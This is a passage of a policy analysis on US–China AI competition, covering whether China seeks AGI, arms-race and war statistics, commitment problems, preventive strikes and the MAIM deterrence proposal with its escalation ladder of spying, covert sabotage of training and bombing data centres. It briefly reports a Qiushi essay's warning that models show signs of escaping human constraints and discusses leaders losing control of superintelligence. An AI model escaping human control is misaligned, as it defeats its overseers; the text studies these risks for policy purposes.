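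Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI. American Affairs, a policy journal, finds that the most influential Chinese view treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. Other Chinese researchers do want AGI but doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to it. They expect it to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, which would make a lead in chatbots less important. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and can mean AI with many uses.

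The Jamestown Foundation (2025) reads the same policies very differently, arguing that local governments have promoted AGI since 2020, that the AI+ plan set national targets linked to AGI, and that the party sees advanced AI and its wide adoption as supporting each other. The disagreement is partly over what counts as pursuing AGI. A target for putting AI in factories could be a step towards AGI or just a way to make factories more productive. The plan's wording does not show which its writers intended.

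*Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes of CNAS, tries to take account of this mixed evidence. Stokes considers four interpretations of how far China is pursuing AGI and concludes that its approach is a messy, unfinished mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley and may never become one. He nevertheless advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI in case China gets it first.

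China's restraint may also be partly due to a lack of money and chips. Zhipu AI, one of its better-known developers, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. A country with fewer advanced chips has good reason to concentrate on efficient models and practical uses. If China's chip industry catches up, its leaders will have options they lack now, so their present policy is weak evidence of what they would do then.

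### Who promoted the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him with approval, adding that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

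Transformer's article, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces how companies have used the story of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. When the government asked for advice on its Action Plan, OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request for looser copyright rules.

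The claim that China is racing may serve its promoters' interests and still be true. Transformer also has an interest in the debate, which it discloses. Its main funder is a foundation that supported some of the think tanks behind Biden's chip controls. The stronger part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is the lack of evidence from China that it is racing. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, makes a similar point about the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. He summarises the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage.

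This makes it fair to call a race between two governments for world domination "fiction", but the word is too strong for the competition as a whole. Chinese laboratories are trying hard to match American models, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says the real race is among mostly American companies. That race could be just as bad for safety as one between governments, because a company can also cut corners to beat a competitor in its own country.

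### Summits and calls to slow down

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a line of communication for serious AI incidents. They had not said which incidents would justify a call. "Super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not for machines that far exceed human ability.

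According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue is also meant to let the two countries share methods of testing AI. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect this agreement, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. Talks like these can make a race safer without ending it, as when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but kept building missiles for decades.

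Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, as Axios recounted in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Trump played down the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A single wait of that length would use up at least half of the four-month lead over China's downloadable models that Mozilla estimated. This helps explain why company leaders want a rule that binds everyone, and why officials who worry about China resist it.

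In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted that the party would come to take AGI seriously and then race to build it. The essay suggests that some people close to the leadership do take the idea seriously, but it presents an intelligence explosion as a danger that needs governance. Leaders who believe in one could race or try to govern it, and a single essay does not show which they will prefer.

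### The objection to "arms race"

Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of military technology, objected in *The frame problem* (2019) to calling competition over AI an arms race. AI is a set of techniques with uses in medicine, trade and science as well as war, so most competition over it is not competition in arms. She also warned that the label could worsen rivalries and make conflict more likely.

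Political scientists generally speak of an arms race when rivals raise military spending unusually fast in response to each other. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, argued that military AI did not meet this definition, partly because it made up less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Later figures fit his argument. The Pentagon's request for AI grew by about 31 per cent a year between 2021 and 2024 but still came to only about 0.2 per cent of its total request. Scharre still feared a security dilemma in which armed forces rushed untested systems into service because they expected their opponents to do so.

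Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also questions whether the race has a finish line. AI improves continuously and in many directions, competitors copy what works, and even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. On this view, the two countries are competing to innovate and to get others to build on their technology, and neither can win permanently. Daniel Remler of CNAS has a more hawkish objection, summarised in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). He argues that officials should measure the absolute dangers of Chinese AI instead of how far behind it is. A Chinese model that helps criminals hack hospitals is just as harmful if American models are better.

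These objections are strong for AI as it is now but less convincing for a sudden intelligence explosion, which would create something like a finish line even though the technology had begun as a general-purpose one. Zoltan Istvan's second premise is that superintelligence would give its first owner a chance to stop everyone else from having it, which electricity never did. Whether the label fits therefore depends largely on takeoff speed.

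### How a story can start a race

A false claim that a race is under way can start one. In the earlier two-state game, with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state should hold back only if it is at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will too. If talk of a race lowers its confidence from 75 per cent to 60, it should race, even though nothing has changed in either country's laboratories. Its rival then has real evidence that the state is racing.

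The "missile gap" is a well-known precedent. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful. The United States nevertheless built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American programme gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to build, though they had others, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

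There are small signs of the same process in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American Action Plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This single remark does not show that Chinese policy changed. Chip controls are stronger evidence, because they gave China a practical reason to build an independent chip industry whatever its leaders thought of AGI.

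Mateusz points out that the race would also be dangerous if AI could not give either country a decisive advantage. After spending heavily on AI, both would end up with much stronger armed forces, less trust and no winner, as in the Cold War, and a proxy war could draw them into a direct one. Doubts about a decisive advantage therefore weaken the case for starting a race, but they do not make the race harmless.

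### Wallace's count

*Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), by the political scientist Michael Wallace, is the most famous attempt to measure whether arms races lead to war. Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked whether the two sides had been in an arms race beforehand.

| Before the dispute | Ended in war | Did not end in war | Share ending in war |
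|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 23 | 5 | 82% |
| No arms race | 3 | 68 | 4% |

Critics soon attacked this unusually lopsided finding. Wallace had divided large wars into pairs of countries, so Germany's fighting with France and with Russia in 1914 counted as two cases. The two world wars supplied many of his 26 cases. If, for example, 20 of the 23 wars after arms races had come from those two conflicts, counting each conflict once would leave 5 wars in 10 disputes. That rate would still be far above 4 per cent, but it would be based on only a few events.

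Wallace's measure of an arms race was also open to question. He multiplied the growth rates of the two countries' military spending, so a pair whose spending grew by 30 and 3 per cent got the same score as a pair whose spending grew by 10 and 9 per cent, though only one country in the first pair was arming rapidly.

Paul Diehl dealt with both problems in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983). He combined the pairs that belonged to the same dispute, and counted a build-up only when each side's military spending had grown by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over three years. Only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed such a build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data were not preceded by one, so the relationship Wallace had found almost disappeared. But with only 12 cases, one more war would have raised the share from 25 to 33 per cent, so Diehl had too few cases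 to rule out a moderate effect.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to reconcile the earlier results by applying different measures of arms races to the same set of disputes. She found that build-ups on both sides made war more likely, though by much less than in Wallace's table. She also found that before 1945, rivals that were arming against each other and settled one dispute peacefully usually fought over another within about five years. Studies that follow each dispute only until it ends miss these later wars.

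The link between arms races and war weakens greatly after 1945 and disappears among the major powers. The United States and the Soviet Union ran the largest arms race in history and went through several severe crises without fighting each other directly. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but the Cold War's many disputes were part of one rivalry, so they are not independent tests of it. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every war. India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear bombs, though they kept the fighting limited.

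### Whether the race or the rivalry causes the war

Countries arm against enemies they already fear, so an arms race may accompany a rivalry that would have led to war anyway. Simply counting how many races end in war does not show whether the races contributed. Suppose there are 100 pairs of bitter rivals and 400 pairs with milder disagreements. Among the bitter rivals, 80 per cent race and 30 per cent fight. Among the others, 10 per cent race and 2 per cent fight. Suppose also that racing does not change the chance of war in either group.

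There would be 120 racing pairs, of which about 25 (21 per cent) would fight. Of the 380 pairs that did not race, about 13 (3.5 per cent) would fight. Racing pairs would be six times as likely to go to war, even though weapons had caused none of the wars.

Later researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by comparing rivals in arms races with rivals that are not. Wallace had looked only at countries already in a dispute, but Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison, in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), identified arms races among established rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and to go to war. In *Just part of the game?* (2011), Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that the danger depends heavily on the rivalry, and is greatest when the rivalry has lasted a long time.

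Even these comparisons leave some doubt, because a government may arm when it privately expects a war, and no data set records that expectation. Arms races probably make some hostile relationships more dangerous, but nobody has measured well by how much. Many arms races have ended peacefully. Britain and France competed over new warships in the 1850s and 1860s without fighting, and Argentina and Chile ended their naval race by treaty in 1902.

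In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable by making it clear sooner what AGI can do. States sometimes fight because each overestimates its own chances, and years of uncertainty about AGI could encourage that mistake. But this clarity would reassure a rival only if it showed that neither side had gained a decisive lead.

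### Power shifts and Allison's cases

The historian Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, called this pattern Thucydides's Trap. In *Destined for War* (2017) he listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. The four exceptions were Spain's rise against Portugal, America's against Britain, the Soviet Union's against the United States, and Germany's within Europe since 1990.

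If these cases were a random sample, 12 wars in 16 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 48 and 93 per cent. But Allison chose cases that historians remember, and historians are more likely to remember wars. Critics including Steve Chan, in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), question how he selected and interpreted the cases. Allison also had no comparison group of countries whose relative power stayed the same, so his total cannot show that a power shift makes war more likely. Wallace did have a comparison group, although his data had faults.

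Several of the wars fit the pattern poorly. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after America had cut off its oil and begun a naval expansion that Japan could not match. The American economy was several times as large as Japan's, and Japan was not about to overtake it. In 1914 Germany was rising against Britain, but the war started with a crisis in the Balkans, and German leaders were afraid of Russia's growth. Fear of future weakness mattered in both cases, but the countries that felt it were Japan and Germany, not the ruling powers on Allison's list.

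A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler used a more systematic method in *The War Ledger* (1980). They divided history since 1860 into 20 periods of competition between leading powers. War broke out in 5 of the 10 periods when the challenger was overtaking the leader and in none of the other 10. This is better evidence of a link between overtaking and war than Allison's list, although it includes the same two world wars.

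AI could also reverse the roles in today's supposed trap. Most writers who apply Allison's pattern to the present treat China as the rising power and the United States as the power that fears decline. If American companies reached superintelligence first, China would face a sudden loss of relative power after decades of gaining it.

### From battleships to software

The arms-race studies measure military budgets, which leave out most of the competition in AI. China's announced military budget rose by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, just under Diehl's threshold, and American military spending grew more slowly, so by his measure there was no arms race in those years. The result would be the same even if one of the countries were a month away from superintelligence, as long as a private company was paying for the work.

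Battleships were also easy to count. Each took years to build in a yard that foreign agents could watch, so Britain knew roughly how many Germany would have three years later. Outsiders cannot count AI systems in this way, so an AI race would lack a source of stability that some past races had.

*Arms Races* (Samuel Huntington, 1958) distinguishes quantitative from qualitative races, a distinction that suits AI better than the statistics do. In a quantitative race, countries build more of the same weapon, the burden on taxpayers grows, and one side may eventually decide to fight or give up. In a qualitative race, they keep inventing new weapons. Huntington thought qualitative races less likely to end in war, because each invention makes older forces obsolete and gives the side that is behind a new chance to catch up. Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906 outclassed every earlier battleship, including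 Britain's own, which helped Germany compete. New training methods have similarly helped AI laboratories that were behind. Huntington's reasoning would fail, however, if one invention allowed its owner to prevent all later ones.

The record of the nuclear age is the most relevant to two nuclear powers, and it is fairly reassuring. But in that period neither side could disarm the other. If governments came to believe that AI was about to change that, the record since 1945 would be a poor guide. Earlier cases would not be much better, because power then shifted over decades. Germany, for example, took most of a lifetime to catch up with British industry. None of these data sets includes a country that expected to fall hopelessly behind within a year.

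The historical evidence is more useful for identifying dangerous conditions than for calculating odds, so Wallace's 82 per cent should not be read as the chance that competition over AI will end in war. The later studies suggest watching for a long rivalry, military build-ups on both sides and a dispute the two sides might fight over. The United States and China already have such a rivalry, and a dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

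## Attacking first to stop a rival's AI programme

A government that expected to fall hopelessly behind in AI might attack its rival while it was still strong enough. The attack would be preventive, because the rival would not be about to strike and might never have intended to. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why states start such wars, and most modern examples involve nuclear programmes. Both the theory and the examples suggest that a government is unlikely to bomb a nuclear power's data centres and much more likely to try secret sabotage, which carries far less risk.

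### The commitment problem

James Fearon, who doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war harms both sides, there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 from the fighting whoever won. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from war, so any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both.

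Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One reason is that each knows its own strength better than its opponent does and has an incentive to exaggerate it. Another is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Suppose the 100 is an income of 10 a year for ten years. In the first year the two states are equally strong, but from the second year the rising state would win a war nine times out of ten. The rising state offers to split the income equally for all ten years, which would give each side 50. After the first year, 90 is left. The rising state would get 45 by keeping its promise, but it would expect 0.9 × 90 − 20 = 61 from a war. The declining state would expect 0.1 × 90 − 20 = −11 from a war, so it would have to accept almost any demand.

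The declining state can foresee this in the first year. Fighting at once is worth 30 to it, while waiting is worth only about 10, even if the rising state hands over all of the first year's income. It therefore attacks, although both sides would have preferred the equal split.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows why the risk of war depends on how fast power shifts. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep the peace through a series of concessions. If it shifts in a single step by more than the two sides would save by not fighting, no concession is large enough to prevent war.

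AI could shift the balance of power very far and very fast. During a takeoff lasting months, the leader would have few chances to offer concessions and could say little about its own capabilities a year later. The government that made the promises might lose the next election. If the leader lost control of its superintelligence, its promises would not restrain the machine. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, applies Fearon's argument to technologies of this kind, whose development may lead rivals to attack. Rendall and colleagues hope that AI could help states make binding promises, but the rival would have to trust the method before the balance of power changed.

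In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive, so he sees less reason for governments to take extreme measures to keep a rival from getting AGI first. In the example, a declining state with nuclear weapons would keep a good share of the income in the later years, which makes waiting more attractive.

### A simple test

A government deciding whether to attack can compare what it expects to save with what it expects to pay. It attacks if:

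chance the strike works × believed chance that the rival's AI would bring dominance × loss from being dominated > expected cost of attacking

If the loss is 100 and the cost is 20, the results are:

| Chance the strike works | Believed chance of dominance | Expected saving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | No attack |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | No attack |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 30 | Attack |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 48 | Attack |

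In this table, a government's decision changes when it becomes more convinced that the rival's AI will bring dominance, but not when only its weapons improve. Two governments with the same aircraft and intelligence reports could therefore reach opposite decisions. With an 80 per cent chance of a successful strike, a government attacks if it thinks dominance is more than 25 per cent likely. If it puts the likelihood at 60 per cent when the true figure is 10 per cent, it accepts a loss of 20 to avoid an expected loss of 8.

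Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, fears a particularly dangerous version of this belief, in which a state thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent and may feel it has to strike first.

The expected loss from attacking also depends on the chance of nuclear retaliation, which no government could estimate to within three percentage points. Suppose retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000 for the attacker. If the attacker thinks retaliation is 5 per cent likely, the risk adds 50 to its expected loss, which is enough to rule out the attack in the table's last row. At 2 per cent, the total expected loss is only 40 and the attack still looks worthwhile.

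The test makes attacking look better than it is because it assumes that a successful strike ends the rival's programme. Most strikes only delay it. If the rival would rebuild within two years, the attacker benefits much less, unless it uses the delay to catch up or is willing to attack again.

### When an attack is most likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), develops a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to three AGI scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

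The second finding is surprising, since most writers worry about the state that is behind. One possible explanation, based on the attack test, is that a state without AGI has to act on a forecast of what AGI will do, and has only ordinary weapons. Suppose it thinks a strike has an even chance of working and dominance is 30 per cent likely. It expects a strike to save it 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15, which is less than the 20 it would lose by attacking.

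A state that already has AGI knows much more about what AGI can do and may be able to use it in the attack. It has less to lose, perhaps only 40, because a rival with AGI would become its equal rather than dominate it. But if it is 90 per cent sure that the strike would work and that the rival would otherwise end its monopoly, it expects to save 0.9 × 0.9 × 40 ≈ 32, and it attacks. A state whose lead was still growing might prefer to wait.

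Whether a government attacks depends on its view of its rival's intentions as well as its view of the technology. Britain would lose a great deal of relative power if an American company built superintelligence, but it has no plans to attack the United States. Governments also have alternatives to attacking. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist whose chapter in the same collection deals with preventive attacks, thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. Attacking American laboratories would interfere with that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

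Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy victories over a great power, and that preventive attacks should be unlikely if leaders understand this. The newsletter Import AI sums up the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It adds that policy advisers who explain to leaders how much AI could change the world may make an attack more likely, but that keeping leaders uninformed seems reckless.

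### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Respectable people have favoured preventive war before. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom recalls that in the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann argued for using this monopoly against the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Russell, because he was better known as a pacifist. Russell generally wanted the United States to threaten war first, to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons, while von Neumann wanted it to attack as soon as possible.

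The United States did neither. In 1948 it had only about 50 atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning Western Europe. In 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, rejected a surprise attack, partly because it would probably not force a surrender and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

In the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. John F. Kennedy's envoy raised the subject with Soviet leaders in 1963, but they were not interested in joint action. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later. The officials who had wanted to strike correctly predicted that China would get the bomb but overestimated the danger to the United States.

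Several attackers have gone ahead:

| Year | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israel destroyed the reactor, and Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| 2007 | Israel | Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Israel destroyed the reactor, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it |
| About 2009–10 | Probably the United States and Israel | Centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 machines, which Iran replaced |
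| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran's enrichment sites | Bombing did heavy damage, and estimates of the delay ranged from months to about two years |

None of these countries had nuclear weapons. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during the 12-day war of June 2025, but it could not threaten to destroy Israel. When the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, governments have considered attacking and then held back, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969.

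In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programmes, and serious proposals to attack them, from 1941 to 2000. They found that a state was more likely to attack another country's programme, or consider it, if the two had fought before, if their foreign-policy interests were very different, or if the other country was highly autocratic. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about much of world politics, so on this evidence American officials would be likely to discuss attacking a Chinese AI programme that frightened them. China's nuclear forces make an actual attack much less likely.

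The nuclear cases may make attacks on AI look more effective than they would be. Osirak and Al Kibar were single buildings that held most of what the attacker wanted to destroy. After the 2025 bombing, inspectors did not know where all of Iran's highly enriched uranium was. An AI model is much easier to hide, because its owner can copy it to other sites before an attack.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

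Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and two colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. His colleagues are Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. They argue that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will disable the project, and that this prospect should deter states from trying.

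The argument starts from the rival's point of view. If the leading state loses control of its AI, the rival's survival is in danger. If the leading state keeps control, it can use the AI to dominate the rival, whose survival is again in danger. Either way, the rival has a reason to act before the project is finished. It can choose from an escalation ladder with five rungs:

1. It spies on the developer's messages, staff, devices and buildings to find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
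2. It sabotages the project covertly. Hackers steal the model, degrade its training or make chips fail more often, and bribed or blackmailed employees tamper with the data.
3. It launches open cyberattacks, which delete code or disable data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. It bombs data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. It attacks many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

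Hendrycks and colleagues think that states could usually limit themselves to milder measures, such as spying and sabotage, and would probably not need to bomb anything. Training a large model is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so its engineers might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. At most companies, they say, one unknown flaw in the office messaging software or in employees' phones would let a state spy on the whole project.

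The attack test supports this emphasis. If covert sabotage has an expected cost of 2 instead of 20, a government that thinks dominance is only 10 per cent likely should try it even with a 25 per cent chance of success, because the expected saving of 2.5 exceeds the cost. Mueller likewise argues that defences that make an attack likely to fail do little to discourage it if the attacker loses almost nothing by failing. But he expects attacks small enough to hide to do less damage.

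Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but they want governments to make it safer. They say each side should make clear what it would do at each step of escalation, so that no one mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities. Inspectors, or AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots.

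Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to leave their data centres vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They doubt that a state could protect a project in any case. Building underground would take three to five times as long as building on the surface and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. The standoff is supposed to give states time to agree on inspections, after which they could develop AI more safely. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

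### Objections to MAIM

MAIM is less like MAD than its name suggests. MAD depends on retaliation, whereas in MAIM each side threatens to attack before the other has used any weapon. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this inverts the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. He and two RAND colleagues had already criticised the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

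An AI project has no equivalent of a nuclear explosion, a single unmistakable event that would mark the moment it becomes intolerable to a rival. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Intelligence agencies would have to judge an opponent's progress from fragmentary evidence, and each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity.

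Governments that attack on an intelligence warning might often be mistaken. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is making a real bid for dominance. The intelligence service detects 90 per cent of real bids and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. Real bids then produce an alarm in 1.8 per cent of years and mistakes produce one in 4.9 per cent, so nearly three alarms in four are false. If a real bid would certainly succeed, the loss from a rival's dominance is set at 100, and a strike has an 80 per cent chance of working, then striking after an alarm prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.269 × 100, or about 21.5. A government that put the loss from striking at 20 would therefore attack, even though it knew that the alarm was probably false.

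Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing these errors through spying and inspections. That could help a good deal, since cutting false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would make an alarm 65 per cent likely to be right. But inspections require cooperation from a state that suspects the inspectors of looking for targets. Clear red lines also have a drawback, since, as Mueller points out, an opponent that knows exactly where a line is can safely go right up to it.

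Dispersing computing mainly hinders attacks on the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But an attacker would not need to hit them all. Destroying one nuclear missile out of 100 achieves almost nothing, while each destroyed data centre slows a rival down. If the rival's stock of chips doubles every year, losing half of it sets the rival back one year, and losing four-fifths sets it back about 2.3 years, provided the chip factories keep working. An attacker might therefore be tempted by a partial success that would be useless in a nuclear first strike.

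The target could still retaliate. Mueller thinks that American and Chinese nuclear forces may do much to deter large attacks on data centres, because crippling either country's AI industry would take far more than a few small strikes. He also thinks there must be some threshold below which an attack would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Nobody knows where that threshold is, and even the state under attack may not know until it has to decide how to respond.

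MAIM could also encourage the race it is supposed to prevent. As Mazarr notes, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could use it to block the attack. That gives each side a reason to hurry and hide its progress. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that deterrence cannot stop states from racing in a true winner-takes-all contest.

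*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is more favourable to the idea on timing. A takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond, although a sudden improvement in algorithms might not. But it also gives nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and without that prospect a rival has much less reason to risk sabotage.

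MAIM is most convincing as a prediction that states will spy on and secretly damage each other's AI projects, but much less convincing as a source of stability. States are most likely to attack covertly. A state that does not know it has been attacked will not learn from it that continuing is dangerous, and one that finds out may retaliate with a more severe attack.

### Three ways to discourage an attack

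Mueller groups the possible responses into three strategies, each changing a different part of the attack test. In the table's last row, the strike has an 80 per cent chance of working, dominance is 60 per cent likely, and the attacker expects the strike to prevent losses of 48 and cause it losses of 20.

The first is to protect and pre-empt. A state can shoot down missiles, hide its facilities, harden its buildings and software, or keep spare capacity in several places, including allied countries. If this cuts the chance of a successful strike from 80 per cent to 30, the expected saving falls to 18 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. But the defender has to pay for these measures in advance, and they may slow its own AI research. An attacker can also look for targets the defender has left unprotected. Pre-empting means damaging the rival's ability to attack before it attacks, which could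 itself start the war.

The second is to threaten and respond. The attack stops being worthwhile if retaliation would raise the attacker's losses above 48. Damaging the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough, since a country losing the race might gladly give up its weaker programme to destroy a stronger one. Larger threats, though, are harder to believe. Mueller mentions that a state could make retaliation more credible by putting likely targets near civilians, the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The threat also fails if the attacker expects to remain anonymous, so Mueller thinks better methods of tracing cyberattacks would be useful under any strategy.

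The third is to reassure and reward. If the United States convinced China that an American lead would mean a loss of 40 instead of 100, the expected saving would fall to 19.2, again just below the cost. Joint research, technology exchanges and greater openness might all help. Mueller warns that a rival who is not reassured may attack out of desperation, as Japan attacked the United States in 1941. He admits that reassurance would be difficult between Washington and Beijing, because each tends to notice whatever fits its suspicions. Promises to share benefits also face the commitment problem, since the stronger state can later stop sharing. He thinks they work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour.

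States will combine these strategies, but some combinations do not work. A state cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce hostility but also make the rival better at attacking. Mueller prefers measures that strengthen one strategy without weakening the others, such as spare capacity, which threatens nobody. He also advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, although companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate and get more attention than the government.

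Mazarr has proposed an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He does not expect the promises to be enough by themselves, because neither country trusts the other. The United States would therefore also gather better intelligence, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and above all make its society harder to damage. His plan depends on AI progress being gradual. He acknowledges that the calm he expects might not last if a single breakthrough could bring strategic defeat.

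*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar, inspired by what made the nuclear rivalry more stable during the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race, as Aschenbrenner proposes, or to slow it, as supporters of a moratorium do.

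Rideout and MAIM give opposite advice about data centres. MAIM would have a state leave them vulnerable so that rivals can stop any bid for dominance, while Rideout would have it protect them so that an attack achieves little. It is easier to persuade a government to protect its data centres, because it has to answer to voters or generals for anything it leaves undefended. But losing the ability to sabotage the leader may make a rival more frightened, and the rival may attack before the defences are finished. Rideout is safer if AGI brings large but manageable advantages. If AGI would let one state dominate the rest permanently, protecting the leader's data centres would do little to reassure its rivals.

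### Games, real strikes and Stokes's remarks

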